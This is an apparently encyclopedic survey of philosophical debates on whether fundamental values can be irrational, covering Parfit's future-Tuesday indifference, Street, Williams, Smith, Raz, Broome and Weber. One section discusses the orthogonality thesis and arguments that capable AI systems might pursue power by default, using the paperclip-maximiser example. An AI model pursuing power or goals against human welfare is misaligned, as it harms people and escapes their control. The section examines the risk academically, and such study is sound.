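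Mamou illustrates this with an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But most also prefer a one-third chance that nobody will die to the certainty that 400 will. We can call these preferences inconsistent only if we assume that saving 200 people and letting 400 die are the same outcome, and that people care about nothing else in the two descriptions.

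One might hope to avoid the problem by using Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the value of an option doesn't depend on how finely we divide it. If C means that Maurice looks like a coward, then

Des(H) = Des(H and C) × P(C | H) + Des(H and not C) × P(not C | H),

where Des is how desirable something is. Suppose staying at home is worth 0 if it looks cowardly and 3 if it doesn't, Rome is worth 2 and mountaineering 1. If the two possibilities are equally likely, home is worth 1.5, so Maurice should prefer Rome to home and home to mountaineering. He does the opposite in both cases. Mamou replies that Maurice wasn't choosing "home" in general, because each offer told him whether staying there would look cowardly. Someone who needed the exact scope of every offer spelled out would be odd, but not irrational.

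This protects the axioms, but it doesn't tell us whether Maurice is rational. Mamou proposes a separate theory of how to describe decisions and accepts that a general argument against Humeanism might still succeed within that theory. If the theory has no rules, the professor can always pick a description that makes him consistent. If it has rules like Dreier's, he counts as consistent only if he cares about the differences he describes. Rules like Broome's also require that he be right to care about them.

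## Are some fundamental values irrational in themselves?

Broome's two rules require us to judge that some differences are not worth caring about. Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care what happens to him on Tuesdays is the best-known attempt to show that we can make such judgements, and that someone can be irrational even if his values are consistent.

### Future-Tuesday indifference

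The man cares about his own pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all what happens to him on future Tuesdays. Parfit explains in Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995) that the man would choose great agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Monday or Wednesday.

The man doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays, that someone else will feel it, or that a god will reward him for it. He knows that he will be in agony and will regret his choice. He also makes no mistake about means, since he books his operation for a Tuesday if that is when he wants it.

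His preferences can satisfy all four axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose we score pain from 0 to 10 and let his utility be minus the total pain he suffers on days other than Tuesday. Agony of 10 on Tuesday then has a utility of 0, a mild pain of 1 on Wednesday has a utility of −1, and a coin toss between them has an expected utility of −0.5. If his preferences don't change, nobody can use them as a money pump. People who think rationality requires only this kind of consistency have to call him rational.

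Parfit calls him irrational, because the much worse agony is a reason not to prefer the Tuesday operation, and its being on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) explains how a desire can be irrational without any false belief. On his view, people are rational if they respond to the reasons they would have if their beliefs were true. The man correctly believes that the Tuesday operation will be agonising, but he doesn't respond to the strong reason this gives him to avoid it. A Humean will deny that the man has any such reason unless he wants to avoid the agony. So the example tests our intuitions more than it proves Parfit's view, though most people seem to share his intuition.

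### Does it matter when a pain occurs?

A more general argument is that a difference in when a pain occurs is not a difference in how bad it is. *Rationality and Time* (Parfit, 1984) discusses this argument through the example of a man called Proximus, who often postpones pain although he knows this will make it much worse. Proximus knows the facts, thinks clearly and does not regret being this way. If we accuse him of choosing the worse of two pains for no reason, he can answer that he considers both how bad a pain will be and how soon it will come. The best reply is that a distant pain will hurt just as much when it arrives, and the same is true of a pain on Tuesday.

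But this argument may prove too much. A pain is no less painful because someone else feels it, so the same reasoning seems to make it irrational to care more about one's own pain than about a stranger's. Parfit welcomes this implication, because he is arguing against the theory that rationality consists in pursuing one's own interests. People who think it is rational to care especially about themselves can't use the argument without explaining why it doesn't extend to other people's pain.

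Parfit also describes waking in hospital, unable to remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. He would much prefer to have had the ten hours yesterday, as would most of us. This preference depends only on when the pain occurs, but few people would call it irrational. In the Cogito interview, Parfit doubts that we can justify it.

Someone who thinks the preference is reasonable can still say that the difference between past and future might matter but the difference between Monday and Tuesday couldn't. That seems right, but then we are judging directly that the day of the week is not worth caring about, rather than deriving the verdict on Tuesdays from a general rule about time.

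### Street's coherent eccentrics

The philosopher Sharon Street defends the man in her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thinks he seems irrational because Parfit only sketches him, and less so once we work out in detail what he would be like.

He might stop being indifferent when Tuesday arrives. He would then start trying to cancel the operation at midnight, so on Monday he might take steps to stop himself. It would be almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. We might then object to how he treats this other person, but that objection is moral and not clearly about his rationality.

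Or he might remain indifferent on Tuesdays, a version Street calls Indy. On Tuesdays Indy feels pain but doesn't mind it, a little like a Buddhist monk who stays calm while walking over hot coals. It then seems sensible of him to have his operations on Tuesdays.

Richard Yetter Chappell objects in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Indy isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because he hardly suffers on them. If we locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded his pain. The man we should be imagining cares about Tuesdays as such and has the same psychology all week. To tell the two apart, Chappell offers Indy a choice:

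- On Tuesday, a machine will make him suffer intensely. It will also make him believe that it is Wednesday, so he won't be able to detach himself from the pain.
- On Wednesday, the machine will make him suffer moderately.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sane but does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he is truly indifferent to that suffering but no longer seems reasonable.

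This is a good objection to Street's use of Indy, who seemed reasonable only because he was so much like us. But in the end it relies on the intuition Parfit started with. Street could accept that someone who chose Tuesday would be very strange to us but deny that he would be making a mistake.

Street supports this with a theory that Selim Berker sets out in a lecture handout, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013). According to her, something is a reason for a person if the judgement that it is a reason stands up to scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. If indifference to Tuesdays fits everything else the man values, there is no further standpoint from which he could be wrong.

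The theory applies equally to an ideally coherent Caligula, who enjoys torturing people and sees nothing against it. Street responds by separating moral reasons from what someone has reason to do overall. A reader commenting on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013) suggests that Street's followers could then call Caligula morally bad regardless of anyone's attitudes. They would have to add that moral truths don't by themselves give people reasons.

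Street says she relies only on what it is to value something, not on any assumption about what people have reason to do, but Berker disagrees. Suppose Ada judges that she must get to Rome immediately, and flying is the only way. According to her own judgements, she has a reason to fly. But if she judges that her brother must get there immediately, then according to her judgements he has a reason to fly, and it doesn't follow that he really has one. So to infer that Ada has a reason, we must also assume that her own judgements determine what she has reason to do. Parfit can reject that assumption, just as Street rejects his.

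A comparison with belief makes Street's position less attractive. Someone might think that the more often the sun has risen, the less likely it is to rise tomorrow, and adjust all his other beliefs to fit. His probabilities could be consistent, but we would still call him irrational. If consistency isn't enough for beliefs, we need some reason to think it is enough for values. Street could answer that the man's expectations can turn out false, whereas values can't. That answer is natural for a Humean, but it assumes there are no truths about what is worth caring about, and Parfit thinks there are.

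### Could he become consistent and still be wrong?

The man may be inconsistent after all. He avoids pain on the other six days and knows that it feels the same on Tuesdays, so he treats like cases differently. Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, notes that philosophers who think reasons come from desires can accept a requirement to avoid such arbitrary distinctions. That requirement forbids a combination of concerns but permits each of them on its own.

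But the man could meet this requirement by ceasing to care about agony on any day of the week. Chappell thinks this would make his error worse. He would be more consistent, but we would hardly think him more rational.

It is also debatable whether the requirement is only about consistency. Suppose "smain" means any pain that doesn't occur on a Tuesday. The man can then say he avoids all smain and treats every case of it alike. To accuse him of treating like cases differently, we have to say that cases of pain are alike in the way that matters and cases of smain aren't. This is a judgement about what is worth caring about, like the one Broome needed for Maurice.

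Parfit's later Agony Argument doesn't mention Tuesdays:

1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid, and to try to avoid, all future agony.
2. If reasons come only from desires, someone who doesn't care about future agony may have no such reason.
3. So reasons don't come only from desires.

Parfit can allow that other considerations sometimes outweigh this reason, for instance when pain brings a masochist enough pleasure.

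Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, accepts the first premise but not the second. When the agony comes, the person will presumably want it to stop and so have a reason to avoid it. Sobel suggests that if someone will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help their later self get it. The present reason to avoid future agony would then come from a future desire.

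Parfit had considered an appeal to future desires in the case of a smoker who doesn't care about her more distant future and wouldn't even if she thought carefully about all the facts. If she gets lung cancer, she will have strong desires that the illness frustrates. Parfit argues that, on a desire-based theory, these future desires give her no reason to stop smoking now, because such theories appeal only to what she wants now or would now want after deliberating. Sobel could answer that this defines desire-based theories too narrowly. But his principle gives the smoker a reason that she could never discover by examining her present concerns, and many Humeans were attracted to these theories because they tied reasons to those concerns.

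Chappell adds that Sobel's principle gives the smoker a reason to avoid agony but no reason to want to avoid it. The principle would also give as much weight to an equally strong future desire to count blades of grass, or to be in agony without enjoying it at all.

### Desires that survive the facts

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines an intelligent man who earns a living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-kept lawns. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis that makes the man avoid people. But if there is none, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for the man, because it would be central to the plan of life he would choose after careful deliberation with full knowledge of the facts.

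Rawls is defining what is good for a person, but Richard Brandt uses a similar test to define rational desire in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly thinks about all the relevant information. Someone who dislikes all dogs because one bit her as a child might stop disliking them if she thought often enough about how few dogs bite. Ada's wish to outdo her brother might fade if she thought about how little he cares.

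Brandt's test requires more than consistency, because people with consistent preferences might still want different things if they knew more. But it doesn't limit what people may value. Any desire that survives the test counts as rational, including the smoker's indifference and the grass-counter's hobby. The man with the Tuesday operation already knows how painful it will be. If imagining it vividly fifty times would make him care, Brandt would call his indifference irrational, but he would call the same indifference rational in a man who still wouldn't care after doing so.

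The test may also remove desires that seem sensible. Allan Gibbard objected that people who vividly pictured their friends' digestive systems might no longer want to have dinner with them, and this wouldn't show that wanting dinner with friends is irrational. To exclude digestion as irrelevant, we would need a way to tell which facts are relevant without already knowing which desires are sensible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Humeans can disregard desires that depend on factual mistakes, but they stop being Humeans if they also disregard desires because of what those desires are for.

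### Williams and Smith on deliberation

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams argues that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. Deliberation can involve correcting false beliefs, so a woman who mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin has no reason to drink it. It can also involve imagination, as when people realise what getting their wish would be like.

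Williams discusses Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insist that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thinks the family are wrong if no sound deliberation could lead Owen from his present motives to wanting to enlist. Elsewhere, Williams describes a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. Williams thinks we can call this man selfish, cruel or brutal, but we can't truly say that he has a reason to treat her better if nothing he cares about could lead him to do so.

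Williams therefore goes beyond consistency by correcting people's factual errors, but he doesn't declare any value irrational. John McDowell has questioned why sound deliberation can correct what people believe about the facts but not what they care about. Williams answers that anyone who deliberates already has an interest in getting the facts and the reasoning right, whereas not everyone has an interest in being prudent or moral. This is plausible because false beliefs can frustrate nearly any end. Williams's view implies that the man has a reason to avoid agony on Tuesday only if sound deliberation could lead him from his dislike of pain on other days to a desire to avoid it on Tuesday too, and it isn't clear that it could.

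Michael Smith thinks he could. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argues that what people have reason to do depends on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts and had a maximally coherent and unified set of desires. People make their desires more unified by finding general desires that explain and justify their more specific ones. Someone who has a separate desire to avoid pain on each day except Tuesday could replace these desires with a single desire to avoid pain, which also covers Tuesday.

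Smith also holds that when we talk about reasons, we assume that everyone who completed this process would end up wanting the same things to happen in the same circumstances. If he is right, a requirement of coherence would rule out many fundamental values without our having to judge any of them directly. Even Caligula's values would be incoherent in some way. But Smith admits that people might not converge, and that there would then be no reasons of the kind we talk about.

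It is hard to see why they would converge. Caligula's desires could be highly unified, since so many of them serve one purpose. Moral arguments sometimes end in agreement, as Smith emphasises, but the people arguing usually share many values to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alex Worsnip's related worry that theories like Smith's either have surprising implications about what people have reason to do, or avoid them by building assumptions about what is worth wanting into the idea of an ideally coherent agent. The judgement that "avoid pain" is a more unified aim than "avoid smain" seems to be such an assumption.

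### Nozick's conditions

Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), tries to find out how much more we can demand of people's preferences without a complete theory of what is worth wanting. He starts with the usual axioms and adds further conditions, of which these are some of the main ones:

- Other things being equal, people prefer to satisfy the axioms.
- Unless they have a particular reason not to, people prefer that the preconditions for making rational choices be in place, such as being alive and able to think.
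- If people prefer one thing to another, they have some reason for this or for having the preference, or else they would be willing to reverse it for a small gain.
- People have no desires that they know to be impossible to fulfil, and no goals that they know they have no feasible way of reaching.
- People's preferences are stable given what they believe about how they came to have them.

The last two conditions extend consistency to how desires and goals fit with beliefs. The first condition requires a particular preference, but only a preference about preferences.

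The condition about preconditions restricts what people can rationally prefer. It rules out preferring, for no reason, the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, because nobody can make rational choices after the world is destroyed. Nozick thinks this takes us a little way beyond Hume. The step is small because the condition allows people to prefer the end of the world if they have a reason, and it gives them no grounds to care about anyone else's survival unless their own ability to choose depends on it.

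The condition about reversing preferences is harder to classify. Suppose we offer the man with the Tuesday operation a dollar to start preferring the mild pain on Wednesday, and he refuses. To meet the condition, he now needs a reason for his preference. If "because it's Tuesday" counts as a reason, the condition is very easy to meet. If he needs a good reason, he fails to meet it, but only because we have judged that Tuesdays don't matter. Nozick himself concluded that we still have no adequate theory of which goals are rational in substance.

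### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent has for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. His stock example is a superintelligent machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. He says "almost" because, for example, a very simple mind couldn't have a very complicated goal, and an agent that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

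Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains how arguments about the dangers of AI use this thesis. A system that is extremely good at means-end reasoning won't necessarily value human welfare or be averse to power. If it is also hard to give a system the values one wants, nobody should be very confident before using it that it won't pursue power. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument, partly because it may be fairly easy to give such systems the right values.

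The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, which makes it different from the Humean view that no goal is irrational. Bostrom points out that it concerns intelligence, not rationality or reason in some richer sense. Even if Parfit is right that a man's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, such a man could be superintelligent and very good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays. A Humean could also reject the thesis, by holding that any mind capable of learning enough to be highly intelligent would, as a matter of psychology, come to care about other minds.

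The thesis also leaves open which goals are likely. Tarsney represents complete ignorance about an agent's goals with a randomly drawn utility function, in which no outcome is more likely than another to get a high utility. This helps identify means that would serve many different goals. But engineers don't pick goals at random, so a goal that is possible for an intelligent system may still be very unlikely in any system that people build.

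*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* objects that reasoning about means is only one part of reasoning. It argues that a system that could reason well about unfamiliar subjects should also be able to reason about value, and would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and suffering is bad. The essay compares this to evolution, which shaped people to reproduce but also gave them a general ability to reason, and they used that ability to work out that future-Tuesday indifference is irrational.

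This objection depends on the assumptions that there are truths of this kind to discover, which Street denies, and that an agent that discovered them would act on them. Parfit accepts the first assumption, but in the Cogito interview he says that beliefs about reasons don't necessarily motivate people. He mentions Christine Korsgaard's example of someone who is too depressed to care about anything but could still believe that she has a reason to do something because she will regret it later if she doesn't. If Parfit is right about motivation, a machine might understand that suffering is bad and still go on making paperclips.

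Parfit also suggests that most people have a standing desire to do what they believe they have reason to do. An intelligent machine with such a desire might well change its goals after thinking about value, but it would have to start with that desire. The comparison with evolution doesn't show that reasoning alone would be enough, because the people who worked out that it is irrational not to care about Tuesdays had always cared about them.

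## Does rationality consist in responding to reasons rather than in being consistent?

Parfit faults the man with the Tuesday operation, whose attitudes fit together, for ignoring a strong reason. Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord explain Ada's trouble in much the same way, although her attitudes clash. They hold that rationality consists in responding correctly to reasons. On their view, incoherence is only a sign that someone has failed to do this, because anyone whose attitudes clash must either have an attitude their reasons don't support or lack one their reasons require.

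One objection is that people can't respond to reasons they know nothing about. In an example of Broome's, Lois has a piece of fish that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois isn't irrational if she eats it, because she has no idea the salmonella is there. Broome concludes that rationality depends only on a person's mind, whereas reasons can depend on facts outside it, such as what is in the fish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiesewetter and Lord reply that rationality requires people to respond only to reasons that are available to them, for example through their evidence. Lois may have no available reason not to eat the fish.

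### Does an incoherent person always get something wrong?

Suppose a madman intends to start a third world war and believes he will do so only if he intends to launch a missile, but he refuses to intend that. He is incoherent, and he also has an intention he ought not to have. To explain incoherence in general, Kiesewetter and Lord need it to be true that anyone who is means-end incoherent either ought not to have the belief about the means, ought not to intend the end, or ought to intend the means.

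The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument for this. Applied to Ada, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose it is not the case that Ada ought to give up her belief that she must register. Then she ought to have this belief, because on any question she considers, a belief is either required or forbidden.
2. Suppose it is also not the case that she ought to give up her intention to become a doctor. Then she ought to have this intention, because intentions too are either required or forbidden.
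3. People ought to intend an end only if they ought to achieve it. So Ada ought to become a doctor.
4. If people ought to achieve an end, and ought to believe that they will achieve it only if they intend a certain means, they ought to intend the means. So Ada ought to intend to register, and she doesn't.

The case of Professor Procrastinate casts doubt on line 4, since he ought to write the review but perhaps ought not to accept it. Line 2 looks even weaker. Suppose a shopper ought to take a can of beans, and there are two equally good cans on the shelf. It is permissible for her to intend to take the one on the left, but it isn't true that she ought to. Now suppose she intends to take it and believes she will get it only if she intends to reach left, but she doesn't intend to reach left. Her belief is true, her intention is permissible, and she isn't required to reach left, because she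 could take the other can. She seems to have made no mistake about her reasons, yet she is as incoherent as Ada.

Lord answers that adopting an end can change what people have reason to do. Once the shopper has settled on the left-hand can, her intention breaks the tie, and she ought to reach for it. Broome and Brunero have criticised the idea that intentions give people reasons. If the shopper's intention gives her a reason to reach to the left, it is hard to see why a murderer's intention wouldn't give him at least a weak reason to kill. Lord would have to say that adopting an end gives people reasons only if the end is acceptable in the first place.

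Kiesewetter argues instead that people who keep an intention they won't carry out are liable to waste time and effort on it. A related argument compares combinations of intentions. As long as the shopper doesn't intend to reach to the left, she ought to believe that she won't get the left-hand can. Intending to take it is then pointless, and there is always some reason not to have a pointless intention. So she would do better to intend neither the end nor the means than to intend only the end, even if it would be best to intend both.

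This argument assumes that people ought always to know what they don't intend, but Brunero's forgetful student Alice does not know this. It also implies that the shopper's mistake is very small, because intending to pick up some beans wastes hardly anything. If she enjoyed standing there intending to take the can, her enjoyment might outweigh the waste, but she would be just as incoherent.

Appealing to waste helps even less with beliefs. Suppose someone's evidence permits them to be either 60% or 61% confident that it will rain, and so either 40% or 39% confident that it won't. If they are 61% confident of rain and 40% confident of no rain, each level of confidence is permissible, but the two add up to 101%. Kiesewetter could answer that such evidence permits only an imprecise level of confidence, not several precise ones.

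The view also has to explain what people get right when they become coherent in the wrong way. If Ada ought to become a doctor but gives up medicine instead, she has put something right, though she still isn't doing what she ought to do. It isn't enough to say that if she ought to register, she ought either to register or to give up medicine, and has now done one of these. By the same logic, someone who ought to post a letter ought either to post it or to burn it, and can satisfy this requirement by burning it. Worse, Ada ought either to register or to remain incoherent, so she would also satisfy a requirement by changing nothing.

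### Raz's myth

Joseph Raz agrees that people needn't have any reason to be coherent, but he doesn't try to show that incoherent people always go against their reasons. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), he argues that philosophers use one name for two unrelated things: the reasons people have to take the means to their ends, and the irrationality of people who neglect those means.

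His account of the reasons rests on what he calls the facilitative principle. If people have a reason to do something, and other reasons don't defeat it, they have reason to carry out any one of the possible plans that would facilitate it, but only one. Someone with such a reason to be in Oxford has reason to drive there, take the train or take the bus. Suppose three films, A, B and C, are worth seeing tonight, but A and B are equally good choices and both better than C. Then there is reason to buy a ticket for A and reason to buy one for B, but no reason to buy both or to buy one for C.

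The principle doesn't mention anyone's ends. Raz imagines Annabel, who has a two-year-old child and cares about nothing but her career. Feeding the child is not one of her ends, but she has a reason to do it, so she also has a reason to buy food. Deciding to kill someone, however, doesn't give a poisoner a reason to buy poison. But Raz allows that worthwhile ends can affect a person's reasons. Someone who is trying to run a marathon every day in August has a much stronger reason to run one on the 20th than someone who is merely curious about marathons.

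Neglecting the means is different. Raz describes a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but says she never intends to make one. Something is wrong with her, whether or not the car is worth buying. According to Raz, her capacity to respond to what she sees as reasons isn't working properly. This makes her a less effective agent, but it doesn't follow that she has any reason to make an offer.

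Raz then argues that this malfunction is not specific to means. A lecturer who believes he ought to care about teaching well, but doesn't, is weak-willed about an end. If he does care, but never writes the comments on essays that he considers essential to good teaching, he is weak-willed about a means. Chronic ditherers likewise fail both to choose ends and to pursue them. Raz concludes that the same standards govern both cases, and that a separate norm of instrumental rationality is a myth.

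The examples show that one weakness can cause both failures. But they may not show that both violate the same standard, since a driver who speeds and runs a red light out of impatience still breaks two rules.

In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, a later reply to his critics, Raz also argues that people aren't always irrational when they don't intend the means they believe necessary. A smoker may have decided to quit and believe that the only way is to stop all at once, but still be working up the nerve. This seems right, but the smoker presumably doesn't believe that he will fail unless he forms the intention now. Like the doctoral student who will deal with her paperwork later, he doesn't violate the more careful version of the requirement.

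Wallace objects that Raz turns the requirement into an ideal of good agency, which isn't what people respond to when they notice that they have neglected a means. They feel pressure to change something at once, but few have ever thought of taking the means as a virtue, and weak-willed people would hardly care even if they had. Wallace thinks the pressure comes from inconsistent beliefs. When people notice that some of their beliefs can't all be true, they have at least some reason to reconsider them. Here, one of the beliefs is about what they intend, so they can restore consistency by forming the missing intention.

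Raz answers that there is nothing to reconsider, because we already know which belief is false, namely the belief that the end is still possible as things stand. He thinks people feel pressure because they believe their ends are worth pursuing, and so believe they have reason to take the means. Even someone who eats chocolate against his better judgement thinks its taste is a reason to eat it. This explains the chocolate eater, but not Wallace's teacher, who may drive to the beach without believing that its pleasures give him any reason to go.

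Broome accepts much of Raz's view. He finds it plausible that people have reason to be rational agents because of the good things this lets them achieve, and he agrees that this doesn't give them a reason to be coherent on every occasion. But he doesn't think Raz has shown that there is no such reason. Raz argues from the case of the ruler and his rival, and Broome's counterexample is the person who could relieve their hunger by dying.

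Raz answers by imagining someone whose only reason to stay alive is to water a flower that will die in two days anyway. It is less obvious that this person has no reason to escape hunger by dying.

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, K. L. Sylvan goes further than Raz, arguing that much of what philosophers call means-end reasoning isn't about means. For example, knocking before entering a friend's room is part of respecting the friend's privacy, not a means of producing a quantity of respect. But unlike Raz, Kiesewetter and Lord, Sylvan thinks that how people's attitudes fit together matters in its own right.

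### Coherence as a separate standard

Many philosophers want a standard of rationality separate from responding to reasons, and an example Stephen Darwall gave in 1983 helps explain why. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes this means using a cleaver, but she doesn't intend to use one. She is irrational, but saying she ignores a reason to use a cleaver would be bootstrapping. Darwall says she violates a requirement of coherence, which implies nothing about her reasons.

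Kiesewetter can say instead that the reason Jo ignores is the reason not to kill Jay. But she would still be ignoring that reason if she picked up the cleaver, and then she would no longer be incoherent. To explain the difference, he has to point out that while she is incoherent, her attitudes must include a mistake whatever her reasons are. But, as before, the shopper's attitudes don't seem to include a mistake.

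People can also respond badly to reasons without being incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a baseball fan who overestimates the strength of her evidence and so believes that the Orioles will win today. Her belief lacks support, but it is consistent with her other beliefs.

Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, rejects the idea that rationality consists in responding correctly to reasons. Broome treats rationality as one of many sources of requirements, along with the law, grammar and convention. Convention requires people to shake hands with the right hand, so offering the left is incorrect by that standard, but this doesn't settle whether people have any reason to follow the convention. Broome thinks the same is true of rationality, and finds no satisfactory argument that its requirements give people reasons.

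According to a review of Kiesewetter's book *The Normativity of Rationality*, he finds it unclear what it means to say that rationality requires something of people if they may have no reason to comply. This is a serious worry for Broome. Calling Ada irrational sounds like real criticism, which would be odd if she had done nothing worse than offer the wrong hand.

Alex Worsnip thinks that coherence and responding to reasons are both genuine kinds of rationality, and that neither reduces to the other. He suggests that incoherent attitudes are hard to sustain when we are fully aware of them. If someone knows that she must get on her bike now to go shopping, knows that she doesn't intend to do so, and feels no inclination to change her attitudes, we might doubt that she intends to go shopping. But some smokers seem to know that they believe they ought to quit and don't intend to. Worsnip has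 to deny either that such people exist or that they are incoherent.

### What reason is there to be coherent?

Kolodny (2005) argues in *Why be rational?* that there is no general reason to comply with requirements of rationality. He appeals partly to bootstrapping and partly to the difficulty of saying what the reason could be.

A reason to be coherent would have to apply every time, so it isn't enough that coherent people tend to do better. Raz compares rationality to hearing, which is valuable although many of the sounds people hear are worth nothing to them. The reason would also have to cover both beliefs and intentions, although reasons for beliefs usually concern whether they are true, and reasons for intentions whether the act is worth doing. People also seldom act in order to be coherent. In Raz's example, John goes to the shop because his baby needs milk, and it would be funny if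 he went to avoid being irrational.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several attempts to meet Kolodny's challenge. Michael Bratman appeals to the reason people have to govern themselves, as he does in the ruler's case. Ada isn't governing herself if she is set on medicine and lets Friday pass. Apart from the problem of people who can't change their ends, critics question whether there is always a reason to govern oneself. A murderer may govern himself very well, but it isn't clear that this counts in favour of anything he does.

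Jonathan Way, like Kiesewetter, points to wasted effort. Someone who intends an end keeps track of their progress and stays ready to take further steps, which is pointless if they will never take a necessary step. This gives Ada a reason not to go on as she is, but other reasons can outweigh it. If her uncle offered her $1,000 to stay incoherent until Saturday, she might have most reason to accept, even though she would still be violating a requirement of coherence.

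On Worsnip's account, coherence gives people reasons about how to deliberate. Ada should rule out becoming a doctor without ever intending to register, and choose among the remaining options. This fits the way people make plans, and it doesn't require them to value coherence for its own sake. But Worsnip explains the reason to deliberate this way by saying that it is simply fitting, and Kolodny might reply that this was what he wanted explained.

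Brunero suggests that the trouble with means-end incoherence is that the attitudes involved can't all succeed. If Ada is right that she won't become a doctor unless she intends to register, her intention to become one will fail. If it succeeds, her belief was false. This also explains what is wrong with the shopper's attitudes, however little her intention harms her. It doesn't explain the smoker's case, because his belief that he ought to quit can be true whatever he intends. It also doesn't show that Ada has a reason to change anything, although it identifies something wrong with her attitudes that isn't just a breach of convention.

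Lisa Bastian (2025) has proposed that we have an imperfect duty to be coherent, which is a duty that, like charity, leaves people some freedom over when to act on it. Such a duty should be easier to justify, since it needn't demand anything on a particular occasion. But for the same reason, it may not explain what is wrong with Ada this week.

Kolodny thinks the authority of these requirements is only apparent. When we tell people they are being irrational, we are pointing out what they already believe they have reason to do. If Ada believes she has conclusive reason to register, that belief makes the demand feel binding, and it would feel just as binding if the belief were false. When people have no such belief, Kolodny can say that they ought to form one, since once they notice that their attitudes conflict, they can see that something should change.

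Bridges (2009), in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency*, argues that this account fails to explain why the demand to be coherent seems to have authority even if nobody can find a reason behind it. One difficulty is that other people's irrationality also seems to matter. Ada's father thinks she is making a real mistake, and he isn't just reporting her opinion of her reasons. Another difficulty is that the woman who intends to poison the office coffee seems to satisfy some requirement even though she goes against her own judgement.

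### The efficient murderer

Now suppose Jo does buy a cleaver and plans the murder flawlessly. Broome can call her perfectly rational and still think she has decisive reasons to stop. Worsnip can say she is coherent but may be responding very badly to her reasons. Raz thinks she has no reason to take the means to the murder and sees no value in her being rational about them, though he allows that we might admire her skill.

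Kiesewetter and Lord's view implies that Jo is irrational if the reasons available to her count decisively against killing Jay. Whether they do depends on where reasons come from. According to a desire-based theory, Jo may have no such reasons if sparing him wouldn't better serve anything she wants, and then she is responding to her reasons correctly. The same goes for Rawls's man who counts blades of grass, though his hobby is merely pointless. So the claim that rationality consists in responding to reasons rules out a fundamental value only when combined with a value-based theory of reasons, such as Parfit's.

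Some of this disagreement is about the word "rational". Broome and Kiesewetter could agree that Jo's attitudes fit together and that she ought not to kill Jay, and differ only over whether to call her irrational. Ordinary usage doesn't settle this. People readily call it irrational to believe in astrology, however well the belief fits with someone's other opinions, and most philosophers who study knowledge would agree. But many people would sooner call a competent murderer wicked than irrational.

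Changing the vocabulary would still leave open whether the shopper who intends to take the left-hand can, but not to reach for it, has gone against her reasons. She has if Kiesewetter is right about waste. Otherwise, all her attitudes may be permissible, and we would need a separate standard of coherence to explain what is wrong with combining them.

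## What did Weber mean by instrumentally rational and value-rational action?

Philosophers who call Ada irrational are criticizing her. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) wanted a classification that would help him explain why people act as they do, whether or not they ought to. It appears in *Economy and Society*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes was published only after his death. Two of its four types of action are rational, the instrumentally rational and the value-rational. Weber's definitions don't divide these into good reasoning about means and good reasoning about ends, though it is easy to read them that way.

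### Four ways to refuse to fight

Weber (1947), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, a translation of the first part of the book, classifies actions by what guides the person:

- In zweckrational action (from *Zweck*, purpose), people use their expectations about things and other people to pursue ends they have thought about and weighed.
- In value-rational action (*wertrational*, from *Wert*, value), people act from a conscious belief that some way of behaving has absolute value for its own sake, whatever its prospects of success.
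- In affectual action, people act on what they feel.
- In traditional action, people follow ingrained habit.

Suppose an army calls up four young men, and all of them refuse to fight. Anton has compared prison with the risk of dying at the front, thought about who would look after his parents, and concluded that refusing is his best option. Bruno is a pacifist who believes he must never kill, and he refuses even though he expects refusing to bring a long prison sentence and have no effect on the war. The third man panics at the first bayonet drill and throws away his rifle. The fourth comes from a village whose men have never served, and it has hardly occurred to him to do anything else.

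An observer would see the same refusal each time. The differences appear when circumstances change. If the army offers Anton a safe job behind the lines, he will probably take it. Bruno will want to know whether the job helps anyone to kill.

Weber calls such descriptions ideal types. They are deliberately simplified, and he thinks an action would very rarely fit only one of them. A real pacifist might act partly from principle, partly from horror and partly because his parents were Quakers. Norkus (2002), in *Max Weber and Rational Choice*, counts eleven mixed types besides the four pure ones, one for each way of combining two or more of the four.

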